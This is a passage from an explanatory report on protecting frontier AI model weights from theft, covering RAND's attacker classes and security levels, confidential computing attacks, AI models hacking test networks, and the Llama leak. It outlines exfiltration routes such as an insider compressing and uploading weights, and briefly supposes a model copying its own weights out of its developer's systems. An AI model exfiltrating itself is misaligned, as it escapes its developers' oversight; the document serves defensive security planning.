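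*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the best open model's score on a general index of ability and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of hacking ability.

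| Source and month (2026) | Ability measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | General | About 6 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December | General | 3 months |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

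The CAISI figures come from matching GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with closed models of equal ability from December and February. The objection is convincing for a thief who wants a general assistant and can wait until spring, because few people would risk prison or spend $50 million on a break-in to get one three or four months early.

All these estimates count from the day a closed model became public, however. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief who takes the weights before release gains that time as well:

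head start = lag of open models + time from theft to release

If open models match a closed model three months after its release, someone who steals the model six months before release is nine months ahead of anyone using open models, while someone who steals it a month after release is only two months ahead. The six months are hypothetical, and developers rarely reveal how long they have had a model before releasing it. But the longer lead makes unreleased weights the most valuable ones to steal, even for thieves who don't care about AI research.

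An average can also hide particular abilities that open models lack. In the summer of 2026, the closed models' advantage was in building attacks. The Decoder reported that year that Kimi K3, the strongest open model at hacking until then, could not manage the hardest levels of ExploitBench in a joint British and American test. The benchmark tracks how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.3 came closer. By Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for the closed Claude Mythos 5. It was slightly ahead on a separate test of detecting vulnerabilities, with 84.5% to 83.8%.

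That advantage doesn't last long either. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking ability. In September, Anthropic tested it against the open model GLM-5.3. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is small enough that it could be chance. Within about five months of Anthropic's decision, a model with similar hacking ability was available for download.

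Those five months still mattered. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders to whom Anthropic gave Mythos Preview used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. If somebody had stolen Mythos Preview in April and used it or passed it on, attackers would have had the same tool while most of those flaws were still there. They would have done their damage by October, when the stolen model would have been nearly worthless.

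The objection also depends on developers continuing to publish strong models. In July 2026 Uren wrote that both the American and Chinese governments had signalled plans to restrict open-weight models, and that China was apparently considering export restrictions on them. If developers stopped publishing strong models, the gap would widen and stolen weights would hold their value for longer.

### What the thief leaves behind

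A thief who takes only the weights doesn't get the training data, the staff or the next model. The thief also misses most of what RAND's 2026 report calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide these into insights about training a model, improving it after its main training, and running it efficiently. The weights contain the results of the first two kinds but not the instructions for reproducing them. Without the third, a thief may pay more per token than the owner does, which is part of Banerjee's argument about the rival company.

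One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this technique before its inventors published it would not have gained a working model, but could have used it to improve every model they trained from then on. A stolen model, by contrast, falls further behind each year. The eight-month halving described earlier means that a given amount of computing achieves roughly three times as much after a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that the computing used to train frontier models has also grown about fivefold a year, so effective computing power grows roughly fifteenfold a year.

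Whether a model's weights or its training method is worth more depends on the thief. A gang without the chips, data and engineers to apply the method couldn't use it, but could sell it to someone who has them. A state or a rival developer that already trains large models might prefer the method to the weights.

Banerjee thinks the weights reveal the architecture but not much else, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents. In that case, the thief could ask the model about them. A reader who commented on the post doubts that frontier models were trained on such documents.

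Insights are also harder to guard than weights. A cap on outgoing data can slow the theft of a terabyte of weights, but it can't stop someone from passing on an idea in a sentence. The 20 experts at RAND's workshop in May 2025 said that some of the most important ideas in AI, such as the attention mechanism in modern language models, are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Many employees need to know a technique to do their work, but few need to copy the weights. RAND found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. The experts rated spying through people and exploiting staff carelessness as highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability.

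Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. Against the strongest attackers, this could include limits on researchers' travel and on whom they talk to, which would burden daily work much more than locking down a few servers. The report also treats good protection for the weights as a precondition for protecting insights.

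Banerjee suspects that an attacker able to steal the weights has probably already taken many of the company's secrets. That is most plausible for a state that has spent months inside the company's network. A state with the weights, the company's methods, and enough chips and engineers of its own could use the stolen model at once and start work on a successor.

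## What security experts judge attackers able to do

How hard it is to steal model weights depends on the attacker. The most detailed public assessment is still RAND's 2024 study. Few thefts of frontier weights are publicly known, so the study relied mainly on expert judgement rather than counts of successful and failed attempts.

### How RAND did the study

The researchers interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security; six government specialists in information security for national security; six prominent experts from the security industry; four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers; and two specialists in insider threats. They also reviewed academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and press coverage, mainly to support their statements and put them in context.

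With the experts' help, the researchers sorted attacking operations into five classes and listed the ways someone might reach the weights. The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for each class. The researchers turned these estimates into draft scores, asked experts what was wrong with the scores, and revised them. Finally, they held workshops where the experts could discuss the scores in person.

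Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, so some scores may reflect the views of just a few people.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND's term for the resources and skills behind an attack is operational capacity (OC).

| Class | Kind of operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, or experienced ones attacking at random |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts, with moderate effort or no particular target | Professional hackers working alone, or capable groups on a low-priority job |
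| OC3 | Operations by cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading hacking institutions | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, including states that can run over 100 such operations a year |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A leading state's dedicated team, working on a single target |

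The classes describe operations rather than organisations. A leading state's routine hacking is OC4, and only its few highest-priority operations are OC5. To indicate the scale, RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and that North Korea spends some $400 million to $800 million on its cyber operations.

By definition, each class can do everything the classes below it can. This makes attackers easy to compare, but it puts money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access on a single scale. OC3 fits that scale awkwardly because it includes both disgruntled employees, who may have a valid login but no hacking skill, and skilled criminal syndicates without a login. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either takes a similar investment.

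### Thirty-eight ways to get closer to the weights

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, each a distinct way for an attacker to get closer to stealing the weights. The researchers included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully on a real system, if several experts vouched for secret cases of its use, or if most experts who commented thought it new but likely. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these vectors, though usually against targets other than AI models.

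| Category | Vectors | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a known flaw in software the company hasn't updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a backdoor that somebody deliberately built into a login product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights |
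| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploiting a flaw in machine-learning software |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a communications line |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre |
| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with equipment before the company receives it |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an engineer |

Strong protection against one category of attack may do little against another. A company with excellent passwords can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer. Some tools are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an outsider full remote control of a device.

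### What the feasibility scores mean

Each vector has a score for each class, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility), which makes 190 scores in all. A score roughly represents the likelihood that a single operation would succeed in using that vector. Success requires three things together:

feasibility = P(the weakness exists, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to)

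Willingness depends on the cost and risk to the attacker. An armed break-in might work but still score low because few attackers would attempt one.

The experts had to assume that the target was an average technology company with only SL1 protection, the lowest of RAND's five security levels. When an attack vector was a way of defeating a particular defence, they assumed the company had that defence. They scored the most capable attacker in each class, under the conditions at the time. A frontier developer probably protects its weights better than that company would, so the scores may overstate an attacker's chances against it.

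Success also means only that the attacker gets closer to the weights. If a theft takes four steps, each with an 80% chance of success, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing it is:

0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

A low score for one operation, on the other hand, may hide a large risk from many. If each of 20 independent operations has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

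1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

These percentages are invented. Real attempts on the same company aren't independent, because the company may fix a weakness after the first attempt and the attacker may learn from a failure.

### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

Eight vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 but more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. RAND interprets these scores to mean that the attacks are likely infeasible for criminals, insiders and anyone less capable, but likely feasible for leading states. That leaves up to 30 vectors that OC1 to OC3 might manage against a lightly protected company. However, a vector needs a score of only 2 to count as feasible, which means that a defender shouldn't rule it out but doesn't mean that it would usually work.

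The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and that guarding against them deserves a lot of effort. They also largely agreed about ordinary hacking, such as stealing passwords and exploiting software flaws. They disagreed much more about physical break-ins, supply chains and the recruitment of spies, which fewer attackers use and academics study less.

Experts' opinions varied on attackers' ability to use side channels and to get direct access to zero-days at scale. An attacker with a large supply of zero-days doesn't have to find a new flaw at every obstacle. States can build up such a supply in ways that criminals can't. China, for instance, requires researchers there to report the flaws they find to the government.

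Most experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were or would become. Across all attack vectors, the experts disagreed more about OC4 and OC5, the two most capable classes of attacker, than about the lower classes. The study's estimates are therefore least certain for the attackers who matter most to a developer worried about states.

### Limits of the scores

Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND couldn't calculate ordinary averages. It describes the scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion. RAND set aside an opinion only when existing evidence contradicted it, for example when an expert called an attack infeasible for a class of attackers that had already carried it out several times.

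The scores are experts' judgments, so a score of 4 doesn't mean that four in five real attempts succeeded. Nobody outside the attackers' own organisations has a full count of attempts to compare the scores with. The draft scores may also have influenced the final ones, since people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen.

The best attackers often go undetected, so it makes sense to ask experts rather than rely on known attacks. But only six of the 32 experts were government specialists, the group most likely to know about secret state operations, and experts can't score a technique they have never heard of. For such reasons, RAND warns that its assessments may underestimate the threat. The assessments also mostly assume that the attacker is a foreign state acting in secret. A company's own government could use its domestic powers to make theft much easier.

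The price of an attack can also overstate the cost to a state that reuses its tools. RAND gives the example of a way to run code through the Chrome browser, estimated at $500,000 to buy or develop. If a state used it against ten targets, the average cost would be $50,000 each, and an eleventh might cost very little. The cost of theft, T, in the earlier formula for a thief's net saving may therefore be much lower for a state that already has its tools than for a newcomer.

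### AI systems that can hack

The scores date from before AI models could break into company networks on their own. AISI measures this ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. In later AISI tests, a newer version completed that range in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

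AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

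| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No runs | – | – |

Both successful models cost $10 to $11 an hour, far less than a skilled human attacker would. GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper overall because it finished sooner. It also succeeded in all 12 runs. A model with a 78% chance of success per run would do that only about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so its true success rate on this network is probably above 78%. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

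However, the conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An alert team might have noticed an intruder during those 15 hours and shut it out. All 12 runs used the same network, so they don't show how the model would do against a different one.

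In a second test, with more varied targets, the security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to try GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking, and AISI says its results support that rating. A model qualifies under OpenAI's definition if it can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. A model that met the zero-day test would give its user something close to the supply of zero-days that RAND's experts disagreed about, and the user wouldn't need a state's research staff to build it up.

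Evidence from real attacks mostly concerns speed and cost. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late November the NCSC had seen such a rise in AI-assisted attacks. The agency thought AI was making attacks cheaper, largely because of widely available hacking software and cheap open models, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. These attacks therefore give no reason to add to RAND's list of 38 attack vectors, although they suggest that attackers can use some of the existing ones more often.

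### Whether the five classes still hold

RAND's classes assume that skill, staff and money go together. A capable model weakens that link because it provides skill and labour for the price of computing. At $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for 59 attempts. If each had the 5% chance of success used earlier and they were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%

This exaggerates the danger to any one closely monitored company, which could respond to an attacker's first failed attempts. It is more realistic for an attacker who tries many companies and doesn't care which one they breach. Few companies hold frontier weights, but each has many suppliers that an attacker could try.

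An attacker would also need a model whose safeguards don't block the attack. The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has safeguards, but users can remove those of an open-weight model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) found that Kimi, an open-weight model, matched Mythos, a closed model from June, on three new cyber ranges. Neither completed AISI's hardest range. AISI thinks its earlier estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking has broadly held. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so if the estimate continues to hold, an open model as good at hacking could appear between March and June 2027.

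RAND's existing attacker classes probably still work for attacks that need people on the spot, such as the 12 of 38 vectors that involve physical access or human intelligence. A model can draft a convincing message to an engineer, but someone still has to deliver the bribe or enter the building. Another 15 vectors fall into the four categories of ordinary hacking, where a model helps most. An amateur with a strong model might match a criminal syndicate at those but not at the rest, so no single class would describe that attacker. RAND tells readers to adjust when an attacker doesn't fit a class, and it could score each vector with and without AI help in a new version of the study.

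Leading states can use the same AI models as amateurs, and they also have spies, infrastructure and legal powers that amateurs lack. AI may therefore narrow the gap in hacking skill between the two without bringing amateurs close to OC5.

The experts' concern about insiders doesn't depend on hacking skill, so better models give little reason to revise it. A model that copied its own weights out of its developer's systems would be a new kind of insider that classes based on human attackers don't cover.

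## What each level of protection would require

RAND's 2024 report pairs its five classes of attacker with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A company at a given level should be able to stop most operations by the class of attacker with the same number, and it keeps every measure from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defence | Security team |
|---|---|---|---|
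| SL1 | Amateurs | – | Possibly one person |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or attacking at random | – | Someone always on call |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 | Two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is more |
| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | 4 | About 100 people |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | 8 | At least as many as SL4 |

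RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers its level is meant for, but only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

### Basic practice and guarded servers

SL1 is roughly what a well-run technology company already does. Such a company encrypts the weights, limits access to the groups of employees who need it, and logs who opened the files. Staff need more than a password to log in, and the company usually installs software updates within two weeks. RAND advises companies at this level to buy established security products, because home-made ones are more likely to add weaknesses than remove them.

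At SL2, the company keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops. A separate system manages the decryption keys and releases them only to people who prove their identity. Staff log in with a physical security key, the company records every sensitive action in a log that nobody can edit, and an outside firm tests the defences. But the whole development team may have access to the weights, and researchers may copy them to other servers that follow the same rules.

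Suppose a researcher who fine-tunes the company's newest model decides to steal its weights. At SL2, the researcher has a valid login and permission to read them. The ban on laptops blocks the easiest route, but the researcher could copy the weights to another server, compress them to 4 bits each and upload them in pieces to an outside account. The log would record this, but continuous automated checks for unusual activity begin only at SL3, so the company might find good evidence of the theft only after it had succeeded. RAND does not intend SL2 to stop insiders, and it calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

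### Fewer people and narrower access

The biggest change at SL3 is that even authorised staff can no longer read the weights directly. They work through an interface that makes copying difficult, and RAND suggests three kinds:

- **Approved functions.** The security team reviews each operation that staff may perform. For inference, text goes in and text comes out. The review has to be careful: a function that returns one weight at a time looks harmless, but someone could call it repeatedly until they had all of them.
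- **Capped output.** Researchers run any code they like on a secure server, but only a limited amount of data can leave it.
- **An isolated room.** Engineers can read the weights freely on machines with no outside connection, and nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

How well capped output works depends on the numbers. In one of RAND's examples, each researcher may take out 1 gigabyte a month, and no more than 50 accounts have this allowance. For the 900-gigabyte model from the earlier sections:

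One account: 900 ÷ 1 = 900 months, or 75 years

All 50 accounts: 900 ÷ 50 = 18 months

RAND recommends a large safety margin because even part of a model may be dangerous. If a tenth of this model were enough, an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take it in under two months. Under RAND's other example, a combined limit of less than 1% of the weights per year for all users, the same theft would take at least ten years, but each of the 50 researchers would get only 15 megabytes a month.

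RAND would also limit access to 100 people for capped output, 50 for the isolated room and 20 for making copies. The experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

The insider programme consists of background checks, regular screening and training in how to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. Reporting is therefore worthwhile, but a company that relied on it alone would probably miss many thieves.

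The researcher's plan now fails at the start, because the interface doesn't let the researcher read the file. Making a full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. The researcher could try to change the interface's code, but a second person would have to approve the change. The remaining options are to recruit colleagues or find a flaw in the interface.

SL3's two independent layers of defence are meant for such flaws. Each layer should hold even if the other has failed completely, and testers attack each one separately. If each layer had a 30% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance that all would fail would be:

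2 layers: 0.3² = 9%

4 layers: 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%

8 layers: 0.3⁸ ≈ 0.007%

The 30% figure is invented, and real layers are rarely so independent. For example, if one administrator can switch off four layers, they in effect provide only one layer of protection.

### Isolation and limits built into hardware

At SL4, the company assumes an attacker has many zero-days, so it doesn't rely on software at the most important points. It keeps the weights in a physically separate set-up, which may be one machine or a whole data centre. Every connection to the outside passes through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code. Staff remove or block unneeded ports and keep phones and laptops out of the area.

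The hardware also limits how fast data can leave, for example by using cables that can't carry data any faster. RAND suggests limiting the yearly total across all connections to 5% of the size of the weights. At that rate, copying the full model would take 20 years, and copying a tenth of it would take two.

The same cap would make it hard to run a popular chatbot. At the earlier figure of ten pages, or 30 kilobytes, per user per day, it works out as follows:

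5% of 900 gigabytes = 45 gigabytes a year, or about 123 megabytes a day

123 megabytes ÷ 30 kilobytes ≈ 4,100 users

Compressing the text would allow several times as many, but still far too few for a mass-market service. A company could build many separate set-ups, each with its own output cap, but an attacker who got into several of them could take a different part of the weights from each. RAND says the right threshold needs more research. Some of its experts thought output caps extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

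Suppose a foreign intelligence service gives the researcher a zero-day that defeats SL3's interface. At SL4, the researcher might be able to read the weights on the server but could not send them out quickly, because the cable itself limits the transfer speed and the zero-day affects only software. Carrying them out would mean getting a storage device past the guards. Changing the interface's code openly would take at least 24 hours, which gives colleagues time to object. If confidential computing works as intended, the researcher couldn't read the weights at all.

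### Confidential computing step by step

*C8s* (2026), a design for running protected cloud services, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describe how the technology works on current chips. For a company protecting its weights, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The main processor creates a sealed area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). It encrypts the memory there with keys that the machine's operator never has.
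2. The AI chip starts in a confidential mode that shuts the rest of the machine out of its protected memory. The hardware also encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the AI chips.
3. Both kinds of chip produce signed reports on their identity and the state they started in. This is called attestation. The signing keys are tied to the hardware, so an impostor should not be able to forge a report.
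4. The company checks the reports. Only if they are valid does the AI chip release the keys for its protected connections, and the company can then safely load the encrypted weights.
5. Code inside the TEE decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out the answer.

An intruder who controls the machine's operating system would find only encrypted data in a trusted execution environment (TEE), but the TEE gives little protection if the code inside it can send the weights out. RAND therefore recommends that the TEE run only code the company has reviewed and signed in advance, and that the key to decrypt the weights never leave it. An attacker might still extract the weights by combining several approved operations that are harmless individually.

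RAND's remaining condition is protection against physical attack, which AI chips lacked in 2024. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device on the connection between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that the attacker can build a dictionary that matches encrypted values with the original ones. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted.

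The researchers recovered secret signing keys this way. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also broke attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, which depends on the main processor's TEE. Two similar attacks published earlier that year, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix for TEE.fail, because physical attacks are outside what the technology is designed to stop. Intel took the same position. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack, and said that the software countermeasures the researchers recommended would probably be expensive.

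An attack that needs no physical access would be more worrying. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, lists a 2026 paper on a software-only attack against Milan, a generation of AMD's server chips. According to the paper's title, the attack extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation key. Someone with that secret could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one.

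A developer with a well-guarded data centre can still benefit from confidential computing, because a remote intruder can't attach a device to the memory. The technology is least reliable when another organisation runs the model on its own premises, because that organisation has physical access to the machines. The developer also needs it most in that situation, since it has little else to protect the weights.

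### RAND's plan for SL5

At SL5, RAND allows two ways to store weights, one of which is on a network with no outside connection. At most 50 gigabytes a month may leave that network. A 900-gigabyte model could be copied out in 18 months at that rate, so RAND also wants transfers to be rare and several people to approve each one.

The other is a new version of a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret key without revealing it. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites keep their most important keys in HSMs. RAND's version would hold a whole model and allow inference and limited fine-tuning, but have no function for reading the weights out. RAND expected public services to depend on these devices but knew of none that existed.

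The other SL5 measures affect nearly everything the company does. Armed guards protect the site, and nobody works on the system alone. The company writes its own software or gets it from extremely reliable suppliers. It adds noise and delays to outgoing signals to defeat side-channel attacks, and makes sure computing time reveals nothing about the weights. Nobody can recover a lost key, and engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a failed service. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unachievable at the time and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

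### The 2026 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn this plan into something companies can build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft, version 0.1. It takes 43 controls from a catalogue that the US standards agency NIST publishes for high-security organisations, and adds instructions for AI developers. The controls fall into ten families, from access control to supply chains. The draft covers only part of what SL5 needs because it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

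The draft's requirements for buildings, for example, adapt the rules for rooms in which US officials handle secret intelligence. They include continuous walls, no windows unless safety codes require them, and shielding against stray radio signals. Racks that hold the most sensitive models need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

Chips take even longer, because designers have to include the security features before manufacturing starts. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor's TEE to isolate their memory and verify code. They want the AI chip to do both itself, so that it stays secure if the main processor is compromised. They also want protection against physical tampering wherever the chip handles unencrypted data.

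Staff would fall into five sensitivity levels according to their access. Only people at the highest level could enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. The company would rescreen them every 13 months.

The weights would sit in "Weight Enclaves", isolated sections of a network that has no outside connection. Each enclave would occupy one site and run only tested, signed code. Large amounts of data would have to be moved between enclaves on encrypted physical media. This could rule out training one model across several sites, or at least require new methods, such as carrying a day's updates between sites on disks.

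The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an earlier description from the Institute for Security and Technology, gave three to six months.

The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers, whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the strongest states, and whether suitable chips will be ready in time. It sets no figure for the cap on outgoing data. Nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that an attacker has poisoned.

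Government guidance is at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (draft, July 2026) identifies threats and gaps and offers basic recommendations. The Foundation for American Innovation found that, outside classified sites, existing data-centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against stray signals. Like the task force, the foundation recommends building on NIST's catalogue until an AI-specific standard exists.

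### The dispute over SL5

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was also the RAND report's lead author, argues that the US government should lead the work. Nevo gives two reasons why the market won't produce SL5. The first is the externality described earlier, and the second is that a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't.

The proposed programme would develop secure hardware and software, better staff vetting and protected buildings. Government hackers would test the defences every quarter. The programme would start with small facilities that run models but don't train them. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, on the scale of OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026. Nevo stresses that the aim is to have SL5 available, and that developing the tools would not by itself slow AI down.

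RAND's experts disagreed widely about whether any defence can keep model weights in daily use from the most capable states. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a significant obstacle to a leading state's top-priority operation. Thiergart and colleagues describe such an operation as comparable to 1,000 specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The attackers need to succeed only once, so the company must keep its chips, suppliers and staff secure the whole time.

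The doubters are probably right that nobody can guarantee success, but SL5 could still be worthwhile if it delays a theft, since an older model is worth less to the thief. A state willing to spend $1 billion on the theft could pay for a top 2025 training run with the same sum, so it would be stealing to get a model it couldn't train itself, or couldn't train soon enough, rather than to save money. Delay is less reassuring if the model speeds up AI research, because the thief might gain a lasting advantage from a few months' use.

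A more practical objection is that strict security would hamper research. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights, so using them would break the rules even at SL3. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the task force's co-leader, warned that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would make AI companies prohibitively unproductive. US security clearances take too long, many of the companies' technical staff are foreign citizens, and few engineers would move to a remote data centre.

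To reduce this burden, the 2026 draft applies the strictest rules only inside the Weight Enclaves. Researchers elsewhere on the isolated network could run experimental code without a full human review and work from secure offices in cities such as San Francisco. They would still be unable to program interactively inside the enclaves, where much work on the weights takes place.

In the talk, Thiergart also asked whether a company could continue to offer inference at SL5. The draft covers only models for internal use and includes no publicly accessible systems. A developer that wanted to sell the same model would need another copy outside the SL5 environment, and a thief would target that copy. SL5 as drafted therefore suits a model that a company keeps for its own research, which is the main use the task force has in mind.

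The task force may finish too late to protect models that can automate AI research. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028, when the task force's target period begins. The Institute for Security and Technology also thinks that, on the default path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. A developer able to build such a model before reaching SL5 would have to protect it with weaker security or delay building it.

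## Thefts, leaks and break-ins on the public record

There is no public case of anyone stealing the weights of one of the best closed models from its developer's servers. The best-known leaks came from people who had received the weights legitimately. RAND counts one leaked top model, or arguably two. These are Meta's Llama and a model from the French company Mistral, and both leaked this way.

### Llama

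Meta announced Llama, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. On 3 March, someone posted a file-sharing link on the anonymous message board 4chan that let anyone download all four models. Nobody has publicly identified the person. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but file-sharing software passes files directly between users' computers, so there was no central copy to remove.

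Llama is a useful test of the cost argument because Meta published the computing time for each model. The largest took about 1.02 million hours on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, and the smallest took 82,432 hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour:

65 billion weights: 1,022,362 × $2 ≈ $2.0 million

7 billion weights: 82,432 × $2 ≈ $165,000

This covers only the final runs, not staff, data or earlier experiments. Within a month of the leak, people outside Meta had adapted the models for far less.

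| Project | Date (2023) | Result | Cost | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | 10 March | Llama running on a laptop | One programmer's spare time | Each user's own copy, licensed or leaked |
| Alpaca | 13 March | A version that follows instructions | Under $600 | Meta's research licence |
| Alpaca-LoRA | Mid-March | A reproduction of Alpaca | A few hours on one gaming graphics card | An unofficial copy online |
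| Vicuna | 30 March | A chatbot | About $300 | Meta's research licence |

The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, which stores each weight in 4 bits. That shrinks the smallest Llama to about 3.5 gigabytes, small enough to fit in a laptop's memory. To make Alpaca, Stanford researchers spent less than $500 to have an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, and less than $100 to fine-tune the smallest Llama on them. The total was under 0.4% of what the smallest Llama's final training run would have cost at $2 per GPU-hour.

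Alpaca and Vicuna show how cheaply people can build on finished weights, but university groups with licensed access could have made both without the leak. Alpaca-LoRA is better evidence of what the leak made possible, because its code downloaded an unofficial copy of Meta's weights by default. The leak also brought the licensed projects a wider audience. To respect Meta's licence, the Vicuna team published only the differences between its weights and Meta's. Users had to add these to a copy of the original weights, and anyone without a licence could use the leaked copy.

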